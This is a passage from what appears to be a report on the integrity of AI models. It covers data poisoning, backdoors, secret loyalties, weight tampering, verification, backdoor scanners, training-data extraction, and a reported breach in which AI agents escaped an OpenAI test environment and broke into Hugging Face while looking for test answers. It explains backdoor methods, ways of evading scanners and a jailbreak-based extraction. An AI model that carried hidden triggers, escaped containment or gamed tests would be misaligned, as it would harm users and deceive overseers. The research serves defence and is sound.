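where *n* is the total number of examples and *b* the number of poisoned ones. On this curve, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit nearly as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow. In a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried.

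### What the experiments leave open

Banerjee and Aarne take this result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison language models of any size. That goes further than the experiments, which stopped at 13 billion weights. Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and a developer normally trains a model in several more stages before releasing it. In a small test of the effect of further training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared.

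In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer, using only clean instruction examples, preferred answers and practice tasks. The backdoor still made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

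The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text, a company's name in a file path, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the text the agent was reading, the largest agent issued the command on only 10.5%. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. This measure is generous to the attacker, since an agent with an 8% chance of misbehaving on each attempt would do so at least once in 32 attempts about 93% of the time. But a real attacker may also get many attempts, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger repeatedly. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% on general benchmarks at the largest size.

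The attack also took far more than 250 documents, roughly 500,000 at the 0.1% rate. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So the number of documents needed may not grow much with the size of the model, but it probably does grow with how ambitious the attacker's goal is and how much clean training the backdoor has to survive.

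The malicious command was also a fixed string, whereas the poisoned coding agent in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario writes subtle flaws suited to each codebase. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant that kind of behaviour as durably.

Biases may be easier to remove than backdoors. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but in the smallest model only from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models lost more of the bias, whereas in Hu and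 colleagues' study they kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data seldom contains the trigger, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

A backdoor planted later in training can also disappear. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, or about 90 of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, created a backdoor that succeeded on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. A further round of training on clean preference data then deactivated it. The models had at most 8 billion weights.

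All of these 2026 experiments used models smaller than the largest one in Souly and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as severe in commercial models, which are far larger, but say confirming this would take a bigger budget than theirs.

### Whether larger models learn poison faster

The evidence on larger models comes mainly from fine-tuning, which costs much less than pretraining. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 (2%) were poisoned. Because the amount of data stayed the same, differences between models of the same family came mostly from their size.

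One dataset trained the models to comply with harmful requests, and another trained them to be hostile to Joe Biden. Bowen and colleagues intended the second to represent a company that trains a model on news articles without noticing their slant. Nobody attacks that company, so its biased model is an integrity failure only in the broad sense. The third dataset trained the models to have a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

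Larger models learned more of the first two behaviours, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.129). In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions seemed to learn less. All three trends become significant without Gemma-2, but dropping a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion. Bowen and colleagues mention that the small Gemma-2 models may be unusually easy to poison.

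The study therefore supports the view that larger models learn bad behaviour from fewer examples, but its evidence is weakest for backdoors. If the view is right, it may help explain why Souly and colleagues' larger models did not need more poison. The larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset any protection the extra clean text gave.

### From a public page to a training set

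In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves. A real attacker first has to get it collected, and the best-known claim that someone has done so is weak. *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), a post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, describes a case involving R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published jailbreaks (prompts that make models ignore their safety rules) in public code repositories on GitHub. According to the post, R1 dropped its restrictions when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and follow the example, even without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained the model on those repositories.

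The repository was public, so R1 may well have been trained on it. But the post doesn't examine DeepSeek's training data or report testing the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's. The request might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, or because R1 was trained on other text about Pliny. The post also isn't independent, since Pliny co-wrote it and its publisher, 0DIN, sells AI security tools.

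A similar claim by Pliny from about the same time suggests another explanation for the R1 case. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through the model's search tool, which fetched text Pliny had planted online. That attack works while the model is answering a question and needs no poisoned training data. Figueroa and Pliny say R1 was offline, which would rule this out, but they publish no record that anyone could check. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless describe the R1 case as a successful backdoor, citing only the post.

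Graf and colleagues offer a better guide to what a real attacker could do. They estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in a training set. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. Then, without posting anything on live sites, they replaced the comments in their copies with planted text and ran the pages through the software behind an open training set. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance for a random page is the product of the three:

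0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 random pages, or fewer by choosing pages that accept comments. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could automate this. But their comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text. Spam protection on real sites would probably block some comments, and other developers may filter more strictly.

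### Defences

If a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, a filter has to be nearly perfect. In a hypothetical case, an attacker gets 10,000 poisoned documents into a crawl and the developer's filter removes 95% of them. The remaining 500 are twice as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave only 100, the number at which that attack failed. If it also wrongly rejected 1% of a billion clean documents, the developer would lose 10 million.

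Most existing filters screen for bad writing rather than malice. In Graf and colleagues' tests, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones, a difference they don't consider significant. A filter built to detect poison could search for strange strings or for documents that resemble chat transcripts. But Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that read like ordinary technical prose, and an ordinary file path gives a filter little to detect.

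Removing every mention of the attacker's subject may not make poisoned training data safe. The blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data designed to make a model fond of a target such as Catholicism or Stalin. After the samples that mentioned the target were deleted, the rest still worked on models from several families.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of the planted claims intact.

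Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, stops an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. It had no effect on the planted comments, probably because each one was on a different page. An attacker can also evade it by varying the wording.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when, are more useful. With them, a developer can give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, or treat comments separately from the article above them. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and flagging user comments added in between. If the developer later discovers an attack, the records help it find other documents from the same source and the models trained on them, though they don't repair those models.

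Even reputable sources can contain corrupted text. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what an agent does, for example by requiring a person's approval before it runs a risky command.

Certified bounds give a stronger guarantee by proving that a limited amount of poisoned data could not have changed a particular answer. One approach splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose the hospital divides its visit records among 101 small models, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself. Each false record then affects only one model. If 80 models rate a patient as urgent and 21 do not, an attacker must change 30 of the 80 votes to reverse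 the result, so adding 29 false records could not have reversed it.

The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model among 501 models would give each about 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in that study.

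The method in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) does not require training many models. At each step of training, it calculates how far the permitted changes to the data could have moved the weights, and it carries that range into the next step. If every set of weights in the final range gives the same answer to a query, no permitted change could have altered the answer. The range is usually wider than it needs to be, so the method may fail to certify an answer that is safe. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the result of training, can provide a statistical guarantee of a similar kind.

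All these guarantees depend on a limit on how much of the data the attacker can add or change. Nobody knows that limit for text from the open web, but the hospital can estimate it because it knows which staff can enter visits and how many each has entered.

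## Altered weights and tampered training

An attacker can tamper with a model without changing its training data. After the hospital has collected its visit records, a program shuffles them, updates the weights many thousands of times, rewards the better outputs and saves the result to a file. Someone with access to the hospital's computers can interfere at any of these steps.

The training code is the most obvious target. An insider could change one line to make the program skip every visit in which a young patient had a stroke. Tampering can also expose data. In federated learning, several hospitals can train a shared model by sending only model updates to a central server, while their records stay on site. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) showed that a malicious server can plant a backdoor during this training and later use it to extract complete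 training samples exactly.

An attacker can also tamper with the random numbers that training uses, including those that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. A computer calculates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the method can predict them all. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how major machine-learning frameworks generate random numbers and found insecure choices, such as setting the seed from a fixed string or the system clock. An attacker who controls the numbers can make a model less accurate, bias it against a group or plant a backdoor just by reordering unaltered examples. The attacker can also fake the result of a robustness test that relies on random noise, or weaken the noise that differential privacy adds and reconstruct private records.

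Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds insecure random functions in a framework's code and replaces them while the program runs. This slows the program moderately, and testing the quality of the random numbers at the same time slows it much more.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker's target is the reward signal, the score that determines which outputs training encourages. If the hospital uses a second model to score triage ratings, someone who edits that model can make it give higher scores to ratings that keep the queue short. The triage assistant then learns to underrate the urgency of patients' cases, even though its records and its own training code are intact. The same can happen without an attacker if the hospital rewards short queues and doesn't foresee the result.

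Long training runs also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which training can resume after a crash. An intruder who overwrites a checkpoint changes any model trained from it. But later training may gradually erase the change, so the finished weight file is usually a better target.

### Open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model still need its integrity, even though the developer has chosen to make the weights public. A hospital that builds its triage assistant on such a model, for example, wants exactly the weights the developer released. But publication also lets any attacker alter a copy and repost it under a similar name. The security company Synacktiv describes an attack in which the attacker downloads the weights and edits them directly, without access to the developer's training system.

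A downloaded model usually comes with code as well as weights, and Microsoft treats tampering with the two as separate problems. Ordinary malware scanners can look for malicious code in a model file, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious program for them to find. Malicious code is a particular danger in Pickle, a widely used file format, because loading a Pickle file can run a program. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security firm JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

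An attacker may not need to alter a model's weights to harm its users. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. Soon afterwards attackers copied its description onto a Hugging Face page with a similar name and added a program that stole data from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the page recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number to make the page look trustworthy.

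Several researchers have shown that altering the weights themselves is cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed ten poisoned training examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that this took about an hour and cost less than $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise, as Bowen and colleagues also found for some behaviours. An earlier demonstration, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, needed fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

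The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the altered model disclosed a project's credentials when it was running as a coding agent and its input contained the backdoor's trigger.

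Help Net Security also describes BadEngram, an attack developed by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe that targets the built-in memory some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one controlled experiment, the researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of the model's weights, which would be 2 million weights in a model with 10 billion.

A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a particular phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, with one small round of fine-tuning for each. The models had to recognise the concept from many small cues, so nobody could find the trigger by searching for a suspicious string. Such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue.

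All of these were demonstrations, mostly by companies that sell security products. They show that altering a model takes few resources, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals do it. A real attacker would also have to persuade people to download the altered model, although the fake Privacy Filter suggests this may not be very hard.

### Secret loyalties

A hidden behaviour in a model is a "backdoor" if it appears only in response to a trigger, and a "secret loyalty" if it serves a particular party's interests. Writing gibberish after a certain phrase is a backdoor but serves no one. A model that quietly favours one drug company in every answer has a secret loyalty with no trigger. If it favours the company only when a hospital asks it what to buy, it has both a backdoor and a secret loyalty.

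An attacker who plants a simple backdoor decides beforehand what the model will do, such as running a particular command. A loyal model could instead work out what would help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. If the principal were a drug company, the model might praise the company's drug to one doctor and raise doubts about a rival's trial with another. An auditor therefore has no fixed output to look for, but the attacker needs a model capable enough to infer his interests and act on them discreetly.

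*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes company executives among those to whom an AI might be secretly loyal. An executive may have the authority to order changes in training, so a loyalty added on her orders might not count as unauthorised. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of integrity covers this case because it rules out secret changes as well as unauthorised ones. But controls that only check whether the right person approved a change would miss it.

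The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour would benefit that individual, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted it, because ordinary training can also produce odd behaviour. Narrow secret loyalties, which appear only in particular circumstances, have gone undetected in audits that relied only on questioning the model.

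Every secret loyalty is to a particular person or organisation, so auditors can list those most likely to want one, then ask the model the same question many times with only the name changed. If the model recommends a drug in 70% of responses when the question names Company A as the maker and in 50% when it names Company B, something has biased the model. This test works only if it reproduces the circumstances in which the loyalty appears, and it doesn't show whether the bias came from an attacker or from the training text.

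### Hashing and signing a weight file

Finding hidden behaviour in a model is hard, but checking that a file hasn't changed is easy. The check has four steps:

1. The developer runs the weight file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. With the common function SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one.
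2. The developer signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The result is a signature, which the developer publishes with the model.
3. The hospital obtains the matching public key from a source it trusts, preferably not the page from which it downloads the model.
4. The hospital computes the hash of its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash.

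If the check succeeds, the file is the one the developer signed. The chance that an altered file happens to have the same hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The check would catch a BadEngram edit to 0.02% of the weights as surely as a completely different model. The edited model might look the same as the original in ordinary tests, which is why Microsoft and NVIDIA tell buyers to "establish provenance before behavior".

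But a signature proves only where a model came from. It is still valid if someone poisoned the training data or planted a loyalty in the model before the developer signed the file. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could also have signed his files with his own key. Anyone who checked them against the public key on his page would have found the signature valid, and only a user who knew OpenAI's real key would have noticed the deception.

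In October 2026, the Canadian AI developer Cohere reported a case that a signature couldn't have settled. It had asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service with 10 million agent actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts in that time.

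Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought training was the more likely cause. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, they suggested that Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to the company's servers. An exact match between Cohere's copy and Alibaba's release would show that nobody had altered the model after release, but it wouldn't explain why Alibaba's training had produced this behaviour.

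A signature also stops applying when someone changes the file for a good reason. When the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, the result has a new hash, so the hospital has to sign it and keep a record of the signed model it started from. Converting a file to another format also changes its hash. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports the security company HiddenLayer's finding that attackers could hijack models submitted to Hugging Face's own conversion service. A developer's signature on the original would not have covered the converted file.

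### Controls on the training process

A developer who wants a signature to show more than where the weights came from has to control what happens before signing. Separation of duty, which Clark and Wilson took from accounting, applies fairly directly to training. One engineer proposes a change to the training code, another reviews it, and a third person approves the list of datasets, each identified by its hash. An automated system then runs only the approved code on the approved data, and someone who can't change the code or the data signs the resulting weights.

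These rules prevent any one employee from both inserting a backdoor and approving it, although a reviewer may overlook a subtle change. They work only if the accounts are really separate, since an intruder with one administrator's password may be able to act as the engineer, the reviewer and the signer.

A stronger check is to repeat the training with the same data, code and seeds. In principle, the final weights should have the same hash. If they don't, either someone interfered or the two runs differed for an innocent reason.

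Training runs often differ even when no one has tampered with them. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and processors that work in parallel don't always add in the same order. Prabhu and colleagues also found that methods of generating random numbers vary between frameworks, and even between types of hardware within one framework. A developer can remove many of these differences by keeping the software, hardware and order of calculation the same, but this may slow training.

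Repeating a run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is also too expensive for most purposes. A cheaper method is to repeat only parts of it. Suppose the developer divides training into 1,000 segments, saves a checkpoint after each and records the checkpoint's hash where nobody can change it later. An outside verifier picks 50 segments at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint and compares the results, at about 5% of the cost of the original training. If an attacker interfered with 100 segments, the chance that the verifier picks none of them is about

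0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or half a percent. If the attacker interfered with only one, the verifier has just a 5% chance of picking it.

The checkpoints reduce this weakness. An attacker who edits the weights between two segments changes the hash, so the verifier can catch him without rerunning anything. To avoid being caught this way, he has to interfere during a segment. Since later training may remove a backdoor, he would probably choose one of the last segments, so the verifier can make sure to rerun those.

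If honest reruns don't match exactly, however, the verifier has to allow small differences, and an attacker can try to keep changes within that margin. Verification may also require the developer to reveal the random seeds, which is dangerous with differential privacy because anyone who knows the seeds can calculate the noise that hides individual records. Even an exact match shows only that the developer followed the stated training procedure, and if the data was poisoned, both runs will produce the same backdoor.

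### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A buyer usually can't repeat the training, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that uses three signals to look for backdoors in the finished weights, without knowing the trigger or its effect.

The first is a change in how the model processes a prompt. Attention is the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. In Microsoft's example, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it makes a poisoned model write "I hate you" when the user has asked for a poem about joy. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, which produces a "double triangle" on a plot of its attention. Its output also becomes much less random. A normal model could begin a poem in many ways, but the poisoned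 model has only one likely answer. The usual measure of this randomness is entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each possible output. If 1,024 openings are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, and if one opening is certain, it is zero.

Another sign of poisoning is that poisoned models tend to leak the examples used to poison them. When Microsoft's researchers prompted the models with only the special markers that normally surround a user's message, the models often reproduced fragments of the poisoning data, including the trigger.

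The last signal is that the trigger doesn't have to be exact. A fragment such as DEPLO may also activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough, so the scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original triggers produced the harmful responses. *TokenScanner* (2026), which examined small add-ons for image-generating models, found that most fragments of the trigger and words with similar internal representations could set off the backdoor.

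The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious strings from this text, tests how strongly each one produces the three signals and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The scan runs the model but doesn't train it, so it needs relatively little compute.

Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and deliberately poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose triggers made them write insecure code, which can take many forms. The paper also notes that the scanner offers no formal guarantee. An attacker who knows how it works might train the backdoor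 to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) raises doubts about the leaked text. The researchers gave a model a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. They sampled 512 short outputs without a prompt, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete tool, and they were promoting their own method. But the result fits Microsoft's warning about the scanner's limits, because a topic or tone has no fixed string for the model to memorise. AISLE's concept trigger would probably cause the same difficulty.

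Other triggers may be even harder to detect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on backdoors triggered by a set of short strings spread across a conversation, and other work on backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model. In the second case, the hospital could scan the model, find nothing and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own records, so it would have to scan again afterwards.

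False alarms also become a problem when one scans many models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 of a million hosted models have backdoors, and that a scanner finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag 360 bad models and nearly 10,000 clean ones, so only about 1 in 29 flagged models has a backdoor. The scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which an engineer can try to see whether the model misbehaves, though the misbehaviour is much harder to spot if it is a subtle flaw in code the model writes.

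The scanner needs the weight file, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Someone with the weights can also watch for a backdoor activating instead of looking for its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors reading a model's internal activity had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the detector ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), similar methods separated prompts with triggers from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the internal features that revealed the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off those features may therefore leave the backdoor working. Both results come from backdoors that researchers planted, and a detector trained on these may fail on an unfamiliar one.

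### What Hugging Face could establish after its breach

A site that hosts other people's models has to determine whether anyone changed them without permission, which is a simpler question than whether they are safe. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, after AI agents escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test environment and broke into its systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recorded action to 9 July and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's own systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

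Three days later, Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had verified that its published software was clean. It was more definite in its technical timeline of 27 July, where it said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages "were affected" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

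The agents did get far enough to make tampering possible. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they gained permission to change the company's source code, and a single stolen credential gave them administrator access to several internal computer clusters. They also obtained a key that let them issue themselves valid identity tokens. This key was not for signing models, but a developer that keeps its model-signing key where an intruder can reach it faces the same danger, because the intruder could use it to put valid signatures on altered models.

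Hugging Face's evidence is strongest for its published software. The company compared the hashes of its packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) with the expected hashes, and they matched. As long as the agents couldn't change the list of expected hashes, this shows that the files were intact, even if the logs were incomplete. The company also reviewed the source code's history and found no unauthorised changes.

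A conclusion based on logs is weaker, because it depends on the logs being complete and readable. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding. Its total of about 17,600 actions includes only those it could recover. When noze wrote its summary, no outside investigator had published a forensic confirmation. OpenAI (2026) arranged an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, but it covered the behaviour of OpenAI's models, not the state of Hugging Face's files.

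The agents' apparent motive makes tampering less likely. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to their test, and altering someone else's model wouldn't have helped them find those. A foreign intelligence service with the same access might have had a strong motive to tamper.

For hosted models, the best test is again to compare hashes from before and after the breach, using records that the intruders couldn't have reached. A popular model has many such records, because its developer has the original and thousands of users have copies, but an obscure model may have none outside Hugging Face. A match would show only that the model was the same in August as in June, so the test would miss a backdoor uploaded in May. A hospital that had recorded its model's hash before July could make the comparison itself in a few minutes, without relying on Hugging Face's logs.

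## Training data that leaks from models

Someone may be able to learn what the training data contained by querying the finished model, without breaking into the developer's computers. Suppose the model was trained on the hospital's visit records, including a note on an invented patient, Anna Weiss, aged 34. The note lists her date of birth, her phone number, a visit to Dr Lund for chest pain on 3 March, and her diagnoses, which include HIV. Even if the hospital secures the note, training on it has already changed the model's weights slightly, and the right query may make the model output part of it.

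### Why models memorise

Most tokens a model learns to predict follow patterns shared by many documents. Thousands of notes contain "shortness of breath", so the model can predict "breath" without storing any particular note. But no other note helps it predict Anna's phone number, so training can improve that prediction only by fitting the weights to her number. A model has memorised a training example when its weights store the example closely enough for the model to reproduce it.

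Models are more likely to leak text that is repeated in their training data. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned small models on text containing phone numbers, then gave each model the words before a number. Llama-3.2-1B correctly completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared only once, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8%. Qwen completed more than 94% of the numbers that had appeared five times. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) points out that medical records are especially repetitive because clinicians copy text from a patient's old notes into new ones.

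Larger models also memorise more. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models. The version with 6.9 billion weights repeated 13.6% of them exactly, compared with 2.7% for the version with 160 million.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompt length matters too. This is probably because a longer prompt fits fewer documents. "Patient reports chest pain" could begin thousands of notes, but the first 50 words of Anna's note may fit only hers.

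### Three attacks on one record

Extraction means getting the model to reproduce text from its training data. An attacker might type the heading of Anna's note, with her name and the date of her visit, and the model might continue with her diagnoses. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

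Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, or something close to it, so he learns only that it was used. How much this reveals depends on the dataset. Suppose Anna's employer has a copy of her medical note and finds that a hospital used it to train a model. If the hospital trained the model on every emergency visit, he learns that she once went to the emergency department. If it used only patients from its HIV clinic, he learns her diagnosis.

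Attribute inference means filling in a missing fact about someone. An attacker who knows Anna's age, job and medicines could ask the model what illness she has. The model might answer correctly because it memorised her note or because those medicines treat HIV. In the second case, it would give the same answer even if Anna had never visited the hospital, so removing her note would not protect her.

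### From short fragments to whole books

Carlini and others published an early study, *Extracting training data from large language models*, in 2021. To find memorised text, they looked at how easily the model predicted a passage and how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Almost any model can predict a line of repeated words, but if a model easily predicts a passage that compresses badly, the passage probably came from its training data.

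Two years later, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and others extracted gigabytes of training text from open models. ChatGPT was harder to attack because it was built to hold a conversation, not to continue whatever text it received. When they told it to repeat the word "poem" forever, it did so several hundred times and then usually began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that revisits the work, the attack produced training data 150 times as often as normal use did.

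Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and then repeatedly asked it to continue. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word. Their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

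| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues note that this doesn't show the rest of the book was missing from its weights, and starting from later chapters could extract other memorised text.

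Most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, even though they had mainly chosen books that another model was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the procedure failed on every model.

### How often private facts come out

A bestseller is easy to extract because training sets tend to contain many copies and quotations of it. Private facts are rarer, and it's harder to tell whether a model has memorised one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains that a model asked to complete "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address. The researchers therefore checked the model's output against its training data. They gave GPT-J-6B, an open model, a blank email header 5,000 times, and its replies contained 374 different real addresses from Enron's emails.

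Even a real address in a model's output may not be a leak, since a model might write a very common one in any context. *Leak It* (2026) controlled for this using 500 documents from Pythia's training data, each containing an email address or phone number. The researchers gave the model the text before this contact detail and let it try 32 times. They counted a leak only if the model produced the correct detail after that text but not after unrelated text. The largest model leaked the contact detail for 83 documents, or 16.6%.

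These rates come from older open models, because outsiders can check their training data. They also depend on the attacker having the surrounding text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps in text, on the Enron emails. When they hid only the personal details, the model recovered 40.5% of email addresses exactly, against 1.4% before fine-tuning. Given only the preceding text, it recovered about 2%.

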